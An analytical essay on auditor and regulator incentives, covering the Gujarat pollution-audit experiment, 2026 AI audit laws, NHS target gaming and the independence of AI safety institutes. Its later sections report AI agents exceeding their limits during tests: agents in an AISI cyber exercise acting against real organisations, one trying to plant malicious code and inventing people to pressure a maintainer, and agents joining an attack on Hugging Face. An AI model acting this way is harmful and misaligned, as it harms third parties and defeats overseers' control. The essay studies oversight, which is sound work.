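AI companies judge their own models and whether they have kept their own promises. An obvious remedy is to have a third-party auditor check their claims. From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire one every year. But an auditor has a reason to please a company that chooses and pays it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where four economists changed the incentives of some auditors and compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements.

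### Cheap audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the High Court of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires an audit firm, which is supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

The scheme already had formal safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Even so, when Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) asked the regulator, the auditors and the plants before starting the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

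Prices also suggested that some auditors were not taking all the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. A firm that did the full work at the average price would have lost about 16,000 rupees. The control board did little with reports it did not trust. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board did not follow them up, but lost.

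### New rules for 233 plants

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. A random draw placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, from a central pool of money raised for the study.
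- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeat tests backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

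Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced backchecks at some plants still under the old rules. The auditors had not known this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements in both groups.

### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for fine particles from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, and they put 73% of all plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The backchecks found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% above the limit. If the plants had been cleaning up just enough to pass, the backcheck readings would have clustered just below the limit too.

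Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported. An auditor who invents a reading doesn't need to know whether the plant is clean or dirty, and a figure slightly below the limit attracts little attention either way.

For all pollutants together, the old and new rules gave approximately these results:

| Readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 85% | 67% |
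| Backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference (false "compliant" reports) | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules therefore removed about four-fifths of the false "compliant" reports, but auditors still put 39% of the particle readings in the band just below the limit, where the backchecks found 14%.

A survey about six months after the last audits found that the plants' actual pollution was, on average, 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because most of the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from accurate reports. The control board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when it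 was over ten times the limit.

The size of the fall in pollution depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, their estimate of it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. In a parallel trial, government teams doubled their inspections from about two per plant a year to about four. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a preliminary finding that the extra inspections did not significantly reduce pollution.

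### The same auditors under both sets of rules

The researchers checked whether the reports had improved because more honest firms chose to work under the new rules. They looked at the audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once, which were 9 of the 42 firms in the first year and 15 of the 34 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants the researchers had assigned to it than at plants that had hired it. Differences in pollution do not explain this gap, since the assigned plants were, if anything, slightly cleaner.

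A stricter comparison is less conclusive. The researchers compared the same firms' reports with backchecks and found that the firms understated pollution by 0.15 standard deviations less under the new rules. But they had only about 1,100 pairs of readings, versus 13,000 readings in the simpler comparison. A difference this large would occur about 12% of the time even if the rules had no effect.

Even with that reservation, the Gujarat study is much better evidence than the railway forecasts or the US Army's training reports for the last condition of the three-part test, that changed incentives would reduce the error. Researchers in Gujarat changed the incentives, and the same audit firms reported differently at the same time, depending on who had chosen and paid them. In the other two cases, researchers could only predict what better incentives would do.

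The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether new staff of ordinary honesty would repeat the error, because it moved existing auditors between two sets of rules rather than recruiting new ones. A scrupulous newcomer might have refused an audit for 24,000 rupees. Most of the work would then have gone to people willing to invent readings. The market would still be at fault, but the auditors in it would no longer be a fair sample of honest professionals.

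An auditor who writes down a reading without taking it knows that it is invented, so the Gujarat case supports only the knowing version of structural hypocrisy. AI auditors might make more sincere errors, like the participants in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment, who came to believe the valuations that suited their side. A bonus for accuracy may do little for auditors who already think they are accurate. Random assignment and a central pool might help more, because they tie the auditor less closely to one side.

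### Four changes in one package

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They expected the rules to depend on one another. If plants could still have chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have stayed valuable despite the backchecks. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee had not covered the cost of measuring.

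Higher pay alone would probably not have been enough. Doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than skipping it, but the average fee rose by only 21,000. Until someone checked, an auditor who took the higher fee and kept inventing readings would usually have made more money than one who did the work properly.

The evidence on the other changes is only suggestive, because it does not come from random assignment. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, with no such jump at the other plants. Audit firms that had recently been backchecked at a plant under the old rules also became more accurate at such plants, perhaps because they realised they could be checked again.

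An AI audit that copied only one of the four features might therefore get most of the benefit or none of it. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the backchecks might have started to collude with the auditors.

### The audit laws of 2026

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of advanced AI developers. Each year, a developer must hire an outside body to audit its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This duty begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

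According to the law firm Akerman, the auditors will examine whether developers follow their published safety protocols. These audits could expose a company that ignores its policy, which none of the studies of published frameworks could do. They would be less useful against a company that follows a policy that has little effect. Like the fines under California's SB 53, they also give developers a reason to promise less.

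California enacted two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, but neither requires developers to have an audit. SB 813 requires a state agency to set up a system by 2028 for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organisations (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may check whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

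| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor | Who receives what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The regulator, which could withdraw certificates | The plant and the regulator receive the audit |
| Gujarat, new rules | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of readings | The plant and the regulator receive the audit |
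| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Presumably the developer | No repeat tests in the bill's official summary | The law sets publication rules for the results |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer may pay | A state agency, which can suspend or end a designation | The agency and legislature receive a yearly report on the auditor's methods |
| California AB 1405 | The state assigns nobody | The client may pay | A state agency, which can investigate complaints and remove auditors | The audited company receives the audit |

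All three laws resemble Gujarat's old rules in how auditors are chosen and paid, but they may do better on publication. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the Illinois bill as setting requirements for auditors' access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results, though it also mentions that some information would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law.

California's laws contain detailed rules against conflicts of interest. Under SB 813, an auditor's fee may not depend on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from examining systems they helped to build. It also bars them from assigning anyone to an audit who had a significant role in its subject while employed by the client in the previous 12 months. But AB 1405 does not treat reasonable payment for an audit as a conflict of interest.

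An earlier draft of AB 1405 would also have banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version only forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply as soon as their work on it ends.

An auditor can lose money by being honest even when its fee doesn't depend on the result. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a developer, and each year there is a 90% chance that the developer rehires it. Its expected future profit is $1.8 million. If an honest but unfavourable report cuts the chance of being rehired next year to 50%, and the chance then returns to 90%, the expected future profit falls to $1 million. The report has cost the auditor $800,000, or four years' profit.

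The threat of removal from a register could outweigh that. If a second team repeated one audit in five and always caught a false one, a penalty of more than $4 million would make lying unprofitable. An auditor with three clients like this one would have $5.4 million to lose. But the threat depends on the second team, and AB 1405 does not provide for routine repeat tests. The agency may investigate when it receives a complaint, but a developer happy with a lenient audit has no reason to complain, and outsiders may never see the report. The auditor's own staff are better placed to notice, and the law protects them from retaliation if they report misconduct. Gujarat could already punish inaccurate auditors before the experiment, yet auditors still falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

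SB 813 also gives developers a reason to want a favourable audit, even though audits are voluntary. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A company that expects lawsuits may therefore look for an auditor much as issuers of complex securities looked for a credit rating.

### Evaluators who need the developer's help

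An AI evaluator can depend on a developer without receiving a fee. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that the investigation consumed about $400,000 worth of credits for running AI models, which OpenAI provided free. METR also used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. (McNerney wrote SB 813, so his office has an interest in drawing attention to such arrangements.)

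METR's findings, published in August 2026, described about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanging messages, about 700 of which joined the attack. The free credits evidently did not stop METR from publishing unflattering findings. But the attack was already public, and reporting a problem that nobody else had noticed would have been a harder test of independence. The choice of model may also have affected the findings, because some AI models play down controversies about the companies that made them. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would show whether it did.

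Access to an unreleased model can be worth more to an evaluator than money. An evaluator may fear that if it publishes a harsh report, the developer will give it less time with the next model, or none. Readers could judge a report better if the evaluators disclosed how long they had with the model, which records they could not see and whether the developer could change the text. AB 1405 covers part of this by requiring auditors to describe material gaps in their access and evidence, but it does not require them to give the report to anyone except the audited company.

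In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators who spend months inside a company should learn more than visitors, and staff would find it harder to stage a good impression for them than for someone who comes for a day. Gujarat's plants knew their audit dates in advance and could run their cleaning equipment when the auditor came. But embedded evaluators may also come to see things as the company does. Duflo and colleagues cite work suggesting that an auditor who is closely bound up with a client's interests is psychologically unable to judge that client fairly. Evaluators also have a reason to soften their criticism if the company can send them away.

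Later that month, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company that dislikes its auditor's findings can therefore give up the arrangement, though it might have to explain itself to the public and the president, whereas Gujarat's regulator could order a plant to close if it did not submit an audit.

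### The case for letting developers pay

A developer may have good reasons for choosing its own auditor. Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and the developer probably knows who those people are. It may also show its records more readily to people it trusts, and it can arrange an audit quickly before a launch. An official appointing an auditor for each company might take months and choose someone who needed several more months to understand the systems.

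In Gujarat, losing the right to choose an auditor did not noticeably make plants withdraw. In the first year, 70% of the plants under the new rules submitted audits, compared with 74% of the others. In the second year, the figures were 70% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. But AI companies may resist more, because studying an unreleased AI model reveals more trade secrets than measuring smoke from a boiler.

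The cost of learning a client's business is a better argument against assigning a new auditor every year. Duflo and colleagues accept it, and suggest longer assignments where this cost is high. An AI auditor could serve a single, non-renewable term of three years. It would have time to learn the company's systems, and would have no renewal to lose by writing an unfavourable report.

Defenders of client-paid audits can also argue that if a few large firms dominate the market, each may be reluctant to risk its reputation for one client. Duflo and colleagues agree that such markets give auditors better incentives, and they found some evidence that a reputation for accuracy brought higher fees even in Gujarat. They add that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without oversight. The companies that hire an AI auditor may also be the ones that read its work most closely, and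 they may value a reputation for leniency more than one for accuracy.

A developer can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. The state could charge developers a fee, put the money into a pool and assign auditors from a list of qualified firms. The Illinois law already requires large developers to pay fees to the state, so such a charge would not be entirely new. It would also avoid the free-riding that Skreta and Veldkamp expected if investors had to pay for credit ratings. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. An AI audit would cost far more, and nobody has a comparable estimate of its benefits.

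Backchecks may be the hardest feature to copy, because two honest teams can disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous, while two teams measuring the same chimney with the same equipment can expect similar results. Paying auditors to agree with a second team could teach them to guess what that team would say. Backchecks would be more reliable for the factual questions in an Illinois audit, such as whether the company ran the tests it had promised and finished them before the launch, because the second team could check the answers against dated records.

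## Regulators that report on their own success

The dated records behind an audit are useful only if somebody in authority asks to see them. For years, Gujarat's pollution control board received audits that it knew were unreliable and did little about them. A public authority can have good reasons to leave a flattering figure alone. Ministers and voters judge it partly by statistics that it collects itself. It gets much of the data from the organisations it supervises, and its work becomes harder if they stop cooperating. People also blame it more readily for trouble they can see than for a failure nobody recorded. An official who orders a check and finds that a third of the figures are wrong has to deal with a scandal, which they could probably have avoided that year by not checking.

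### The eight-minute target

England's National Health Service (NHS) treats people largely free of charge, and for decades it rationed planned treatment by making patients wait. From 2001 the Department of Health gave each NHS organisation a yearly rating of zero to three stars. The ratings covered about 50 kinds of target, but a few key targets mattered most. The results were public, and managers who did badly could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this system "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet planning.

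One key target was for ambulances to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies, known as Category A calls, within eight minutes. The target dated from 1996, but in 1999–2000 some ambulance services managed only 40%. The target began to count towards the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

The Commission for Health Improvement, which inspected the NHS at the time, looked at individual response times. If staff record times honestly, the number of arrivals should fall gradually from one minute to the next. At some services, the number jumped at eight minutes and then dropped sharply. The commission found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" times to bring them under the eight-minute limit.

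A service just below the target needed to change only a few records to meet it. Suppose it receives 1,000 Category A calls and reaches 690 of the patients within eight minutes and another 80 during the ninth minute. Its true score is 69%, but if it records those 80 as just under eight minutes, it reports 77% and passes. Misrecording ninth-minute arrivals cannot explain a rise from 40% to 75%, because 35% of all the ambulances would have to arrive in that one minute.

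Services could also improve their scores without altering a record. They disagreed about when the clock started, and a service that started it a minute later would take a minute off every recorded response time. The share of emergency calls they put in Category A ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff who followed their own service's definitions could report these times in good faith, whereas someone who changed 8:40 to 7:59 knew that the new figure was false. There were also strong allegations that some services had moved depots from the countryside to towns, which would have improved the actual service for townspeople but worsened it for rural patients.

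### How much of the improvement was real?

Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. The official success rate in 2004/05 was 96%, but in an independent survey only 77% of patients said they had been out within that time, up from 69% two years earlier. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, which could explain some or all of the 19-point gap between the two 2004/05 figures. If they misjudged to the same extent in both years, the service still improved by about 8 points.

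Some hospitals met the target with temporary measures or by moving the wait elsewhere. According to surveys by the British Medical Association, hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. A separate target required hospitals to find a bed for emergency patients within 12 hours of admission, and some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

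The largest reported improvement was in waits for planned hospital admission. By the end of March 2003 almost nobody in England had officially waited more than 12 months, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. But some of the English records were wrong. In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In 2002 the Audit Commission spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

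Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, tested whether the targets had really shortened waits. They compared England with Scotland, which had broadly similar health policies until 1999 and then set weaker targets without penalties for managers. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in Scotland from the change in England to cancel out anything that affected both countries equally. They estimated that the English regime reduced the number of people waiting more than six months by about 20%, and more than a year by nearly 60%.

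The researchers found a reduction in both published and unpublished figures, though its size depended on the data they used. The unpublished figures are particularly useful because managers presumably had less reason to improve numbers the public would not see. The researchers also addressed the possibility that waits fell because England's health spending grew faster than Scotland's. They could not measure side effects.

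A major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and the true number is probably higher. A health minister could therefore say truthfully that patients were waiting less time for a first appointment and still give the public a false picture of the eye clinic.

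The "corrected" times and misreported lists would meet the first condition of the three-part test, because they made the organisations look better. Many separate organisations did this, so it did not depend on a few people. The comparison with Scotland shows that pressure on managers changed waiting times, but it did not measure whether pressure increased false recording. Some false recording began before the star ratings, since three of the nine trusts in the National Audit Office's report had been adjusting their lists for about three years or more by 2001. Waiting-time targets already existed then, but with weaker penalties.

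### Why nobody looked closely

Nearly everyone involved had a reason not to check the figures carefully. The government had promised in 2000 to cut the maximum wait for planned admission from 18 months to six by the end of 2005, and proof of false records would have undermined its success. Managers supplied much of the data and could lose their jobs over it. Most of the inspectors and regulators had only limited independence, and the commission that published the star ratings would have had to question its own work.

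Bevan and Hood call the result an "audit hole". The ratings covered about 600 NHS organisations, which many official bodies inspected, but nobody systematically audited the data. Bevan and Hood mention a suspicious interpretation, that ministers were playing a "Nelson's eye" game, named after the admiral who held a telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing an order. Soviet factory managers and the officials who supervised them wanted the same targets met, so the officials knowingly ignored false reports or even encouraged them.

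The English evidence does not prove that ministers deliberately ignored false recording. Public bodies discovered much of it and published their findings. Trusts identified four of the nine cases of adjusted waiting lists themselves, though the other five were discovered only after pressure from outsiders. These checks were too scattered to show how common the practice was. A minister who quoted the 96% figure may have sincerely believed it, since officials had never given him a better one.

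Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets, but with regular audits of the data and some uncertainty about exactly what inspectors would measure and when, just as drivers may know about a speed camera but not whether it is switched on. They also recommended in-person visits, because staff often tip off inspectors. But when they wrote, the government was moving responsibility for auditing data quality to a commission with no physical presence in NHS organisations.

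### What AI institutes can demand

The British government set up its AI institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It gave the institute no legal power to make a company hand over a model or delay a launch. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also relies on voluntary agreements with developers. The EU's AI Office belongs to the European Commission, which has much stronger powers. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can, from August 2026, demand documents and access to a general-purpose model. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

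Developers voluntarily give AISI and CAISI valuable access to their models. Developers usually protect their most capable models with filters that block dangerous requests. In its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, AISI explains that it can switch these filters off because it is a "trusted testing partner". The American models whose abilities CAISI measured for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also ran without such filters. If a developer withdrew this access, AISI and CAISI could test only what any customer can use.

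In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) uses three conditions for accountability: an overseer must be able to see what the other party does, make it justify its conduct and impose consequences. Rost rates the American regulator of medical devices as strong on all three, because it reviews devices before sale and can order recalls. AISI can see a good deal, but it cannot stop a release.

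The public may not realise that AISI can test AI models but cannot block their release. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* that some well-meant efforts to scrutinise AI are decoys that create an illusion of accountability while leaving the industry's power unexamined. AISI could have this effect by reassuring people who never ask what it does. To find out, researchers could survey people on whether they think AISI has to approve a model before its release.

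The institutes also decide what to publish. AISI (2024) reported on five models already in public use without naming them, while its August 2026 report named the models that had misbehaved. CAISI keeps some of its tests private so that developers cannot train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the questions. EU officials must protect companies' trade secrets, so some of what they learn may never become public.

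Each body also has a mandate that makes some findings more welcome than others. AISI exists to find dangers, and would struggle to justify its budget if it never found any. When the Commerce Department gave CAISI its present name in June 2025, it asked the centre to assess American and rival AI systems and the state of international competition, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A finding that American models lead serves that mandate. The European Commission enforces the AI Act but also wants European firms to adopt AI. These incentives could lead a body to slant its reports, but they are not evidence that any has done so.

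### Eight months or two?

In May 2026 CAISI published an evaluation concluding that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results put V4 roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI wrote only that the American lead tends to be roughly eight months, but The Decoder's headline, *China is falling behind in the AI race*, suggested that the gap was growing.

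The disagreement depends heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI's summary covers nine tests in five fields. V4 was far behind Opus 4.6 on only three of them: hacking challenges, moving software from one programming language to another, and abstract puzzles. Simple averages of CAISI's figures show how much these three matter:

| Average score | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The three tests above | 41% | 56% |
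| The other six tests | 88% | 87% |
| All nine tests, counted equally | 72% | 77% |
| All five fields, counted equally | 63% | 71% |

CAISI gives the five fields equal weight, although the summary has three tests for mathematics and only one each for hacking and abstract reasoning. As a result, the three tests on which V4 did badly make up half the total in the last row. V4 is behind whether fields or tests are weighted equally, but weighting fields equally widens the gap from about 5 points to about 8.

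CAISI's headline comparison does not use these averages. It combines the results with older tests in a statistical model, in which the chance that an AI model solves a task is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. Each model gets a single θ for every subject. This is convenient for drawing a trend, but it cannot show that V4 matches Opus 4.6 in mathematics and trails it badly in hacking.

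The report addresses the suspicion that CAISI picked tests on which the Chinese model would do badly. CAISI says that it "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite" and did not choose tests based on results. That would rule out the kind of selection that inflated credit ratings, although CAISI does not say there when it made the commitment or where it recorded it. The commitment would not settle whether the five fields deserve equal weight, because a set of tests chosen in advance can still be slanted. But CAISI had a good reason to include two of the three tests on which V4 did badly, because their questions are not public and DeepSeek is therefore less likely to have trained the model on them.

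CAISI took other steps that support its credibility. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. In 2025 CAISI had announced that DeepSeek's earlier models lagged behind American ones in cost as well as performance, so it was willing to publish a comparison less favourable to the United States when the results changed.

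Its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was more favourable still. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out, and about level with an American model released six months earlier. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried hijacked it. These findings are hard to explain if CAISI publishes only what suits American companies, though they don't rule out a slant in how it weighs its tests.

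CAISI also depends on some developers more than others. It could download the Chinese models and run them on its own servers, so it did not need DeepSeek's or Z.ai's permission. It needs American companies' help to test their closed models without filters, and a harsh report could put that help at risk. Neither report shows that CAISI went easy on anyone for this reason. Researchers could check for this by comparing its reports on American models that anyone can download with its reports on those it needs permission to test. If CAISI judged the second group more favourably on the same evidence, its need for access would be a more likely explanation than national loyalty.

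### Nineteen actions on the open internet

AISI's August 2026 report is the best evidence against capture, a regulator's tendency to serve the industry it supervises. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of their systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AI agents had been attempting a hacking exercise on that system, in 122 runs with seven models. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, spread over ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

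AISI named both companies, although it depends on them for access. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*, Anthropic thanked the institute for its leadership, and OpenAI called for better testing standards across the industry. Neither company seems to have publicly punished AISI for the report. But AISI would have found it difficult to stay silent, because the agent had proposed its code on a public website and argued with real people there. Both companies had already reported similar incidents of their own.

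AISI's admissions about itself are more impressive. It had left internet access open without reassessing the risk quickly enough as models improved, and nobody was monitoring the exercise live. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look unsolvable to the agent unless it exceeded its limits. An institute that cared only about its reputation could have blamed the models and left out some of this.

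Even so, AISI described its own performance generously. It called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and said it had contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The agents had begun to misbehave on 25 July, three days before the discovery, and general network monitoring detected the misbehaviour only after it had happened. The report includes all of this, but it gives the containment time near the beginning and the dates much later.

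The headline figure of ten runs out of 122, or about 8%, also understates how often one model behaved this way. Both of Sol's actions happened in a single run, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine, out of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it. That is about 21%, compared with 3% for Sol and none for the other five models. The 21% is a rough guide, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

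AISI has an incentive to sound the alarm and another to stay on good terms with developers, but its report does not clearly show the influence of either. If it had only wanted to justify its existence, it could have put the 21% figure in the first paragraph. Instead, it warned readers that it had seen few events, under unusual conditions, and that the agents may have believed they were in a fictional scenario.

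AISI is now searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed. Reporting what it finds will be a harder test of its candour, because this time outsiders may not know that anything happened.

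## Whether anyone is to blame

If new staff of ordinary honesty would repeat a misrepresentation, it may seem unfair to blame the staff who happen to be there now. The argument for their innocence runs as follows:

1. Each person did what a reasonable person would have done in that post.
2. No single person's refusal would have changed the outcome.
3. No one knew the whole.
4. Therefore no one is a hypocrite.

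Each premise is sometimes true. The argument is weak when people know that a statement is false, because they can't plead ignorance. An auditor in Gujarat who wrote down a reading he had never taken could say in his defence only that the fee was too low for honest work and that another firm would have done the same.

### What a reasonable person would do

A person can lose a promotion or a job by being honest, and most people accept that avoiding a serious enough loss excuses dishonesty. On Carey's account in *Hypocrisy and Epistemic Injustice* (2024), a hypocrite is someone who misrepresents, without a good excuse, how well he keeps the standards he publicly endorses. A gay person who condemns homosexuality in public because he fears for his safety is not a hypocrite on this account, since honesty would bring burdens he ought not to have to bear. It is less clear whether a delayed promotion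 counts as such a burden.

The neuroscientist Tal Yarkoni argues in *No, it's not The Incentives—it's you* (2018) that people accept this kind of excuse too easily. He had in mind colleagues who leave failed studies out of their papers and say they need publications to get a permanent job. He agrees that the incentives are bad. But the psychologist Diederik Stapel, who fabricated data for more than 50 publications, also blamed the pressure to publish, and Yarkoni had never heard a colleague seriously accept that as a justification. Most researchers face the same pressure and never invent data, so they can evidently resist it when they think giving in would be wrong. Yarkoni suspects they give in on smaller matters because blaming the system is easier than accepting the consequences of resisting.

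He also doubts that refusing to cut corners hurts a career as much as people assume. He guesses that cutting corners might raise a young researcher's chance of a permanent post from 7% to 11%. By those numbers, 25 researchers would have to cut corners for one of them to get a job because of it. Since the number of jobs is more or less fixed, that person would take the job from somebody else, perhaps somebody who reported every study.

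In the LessWrong discussion *Tal Yarkoni*, Rohin Shah criticised the essay point by point. He thought fierce competition for a few jobs was exactly where one should expect people to follow the incentives. He guessed that, for those who do become professors, following them might have raised the chance from 20% to 80%, though neither he nor Yarkoni had data. He also rejected the accusation that people who cut corners treat themselves as special, arguing that no single cannabis smoker is claiming a privilege if the law against it goes unenforced and everyone ignores it.

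Shah also objects, more broadly, that there are too many bad incentives for anyone to resist them all. He thinks people should go along with most of them and resist only in a few areas they choose. Another participant largely agreed, but made exceptions for institutions whose purpose is to find the truth and for those directly responsible for very dangerous technology. A safety report from an AI company arguably falls under both exceptions, because it is supposed to tell readers the truth about a technology that may be dangerous.

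Much of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "reasonable", which can describe what most people would do or what a person can justify doing. The three-part test concerns only the first. If nine out of ten newcomers would shade a risk estimate, the shading is structural, but it may still be wrong, just as speeding may be wrong when most drivers do it. The tenth newcomer then deserves unusual credit, and a manager who fires the other nine will probably replace them with people who would do the same.

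Yarkoni and Shah did agree about one excuse, that researchers will behave better once they have a secure post. Yarkoni knew at least half a dozen who had made that promise, and as far as he knew, none had kept it in any meaningful way. After getting tenure, they had students who needed publications too.

### Many hands

Refusing would often have changed nothing. If a press officer declines to write a misleading announcement, a colleague may write it the same afternoon.

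In a 1980 article, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He preferred to judge officials one at a time, by asking whether each contributed to the outcome and whether each acted in ignorance or under compulsion. One common alternative, blaming whoever is at the top, can fault someone who had no way to prevent the result. Another, blaming the whole organisation, treats a clerk and a minister alike.

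On this approach, it is not much of an excuse that someone else would have done the same. If it were, each of ten willing colleagues could point to the other nine, and nobody would be responsible for something that all ten were prepared to do. Responsibility is also not divided among the people who share it, so five people who push a car off a cliff are not each guilty of only a fifth of the damage.

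People also tend to underestimate the effect of refusing. In the earlier example, five managers each cut a risk estimate by a fifth, which reduced it from 10% to 3.3%. If one of them had passed on the figure she received unchanged, the director would have announced 4.1%, which is a quarter higher. In other cases, a single answer can decide the outcome. On the night before the Challenger launch, a NASA manager said he would not launch against the contractor's advice, so the contractor's managers could probably have stopped the launch by repeating that advice.

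The excuse is better where a custom is already established, as in the US Army's training reports, because one honest report makes its author look bad and leaves the custom intact. Even there, a written objection can have some effect, since anyone who reads it can no longer say they didn't know.

### Not knowing and not asking

The best support for the premise about ignorance is that nobody can be expected to act on a fact they had no reason to suspect, and most staff in a large organisation know only a small part of what it does. But a person seldom needs to know everything to see that something is wrong. An engineer who knows that her own team skipped a test has enough information to question a statement that the company ran every test, even if she knows nothing about the other teams.

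Criminal law has rules for people who could have known something but deliberately avoided finding out. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, a person who is aware of a "high probability" that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes it does not exist. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court also required deliberate steps to avoid finding out, so mere carelessness is not enough.

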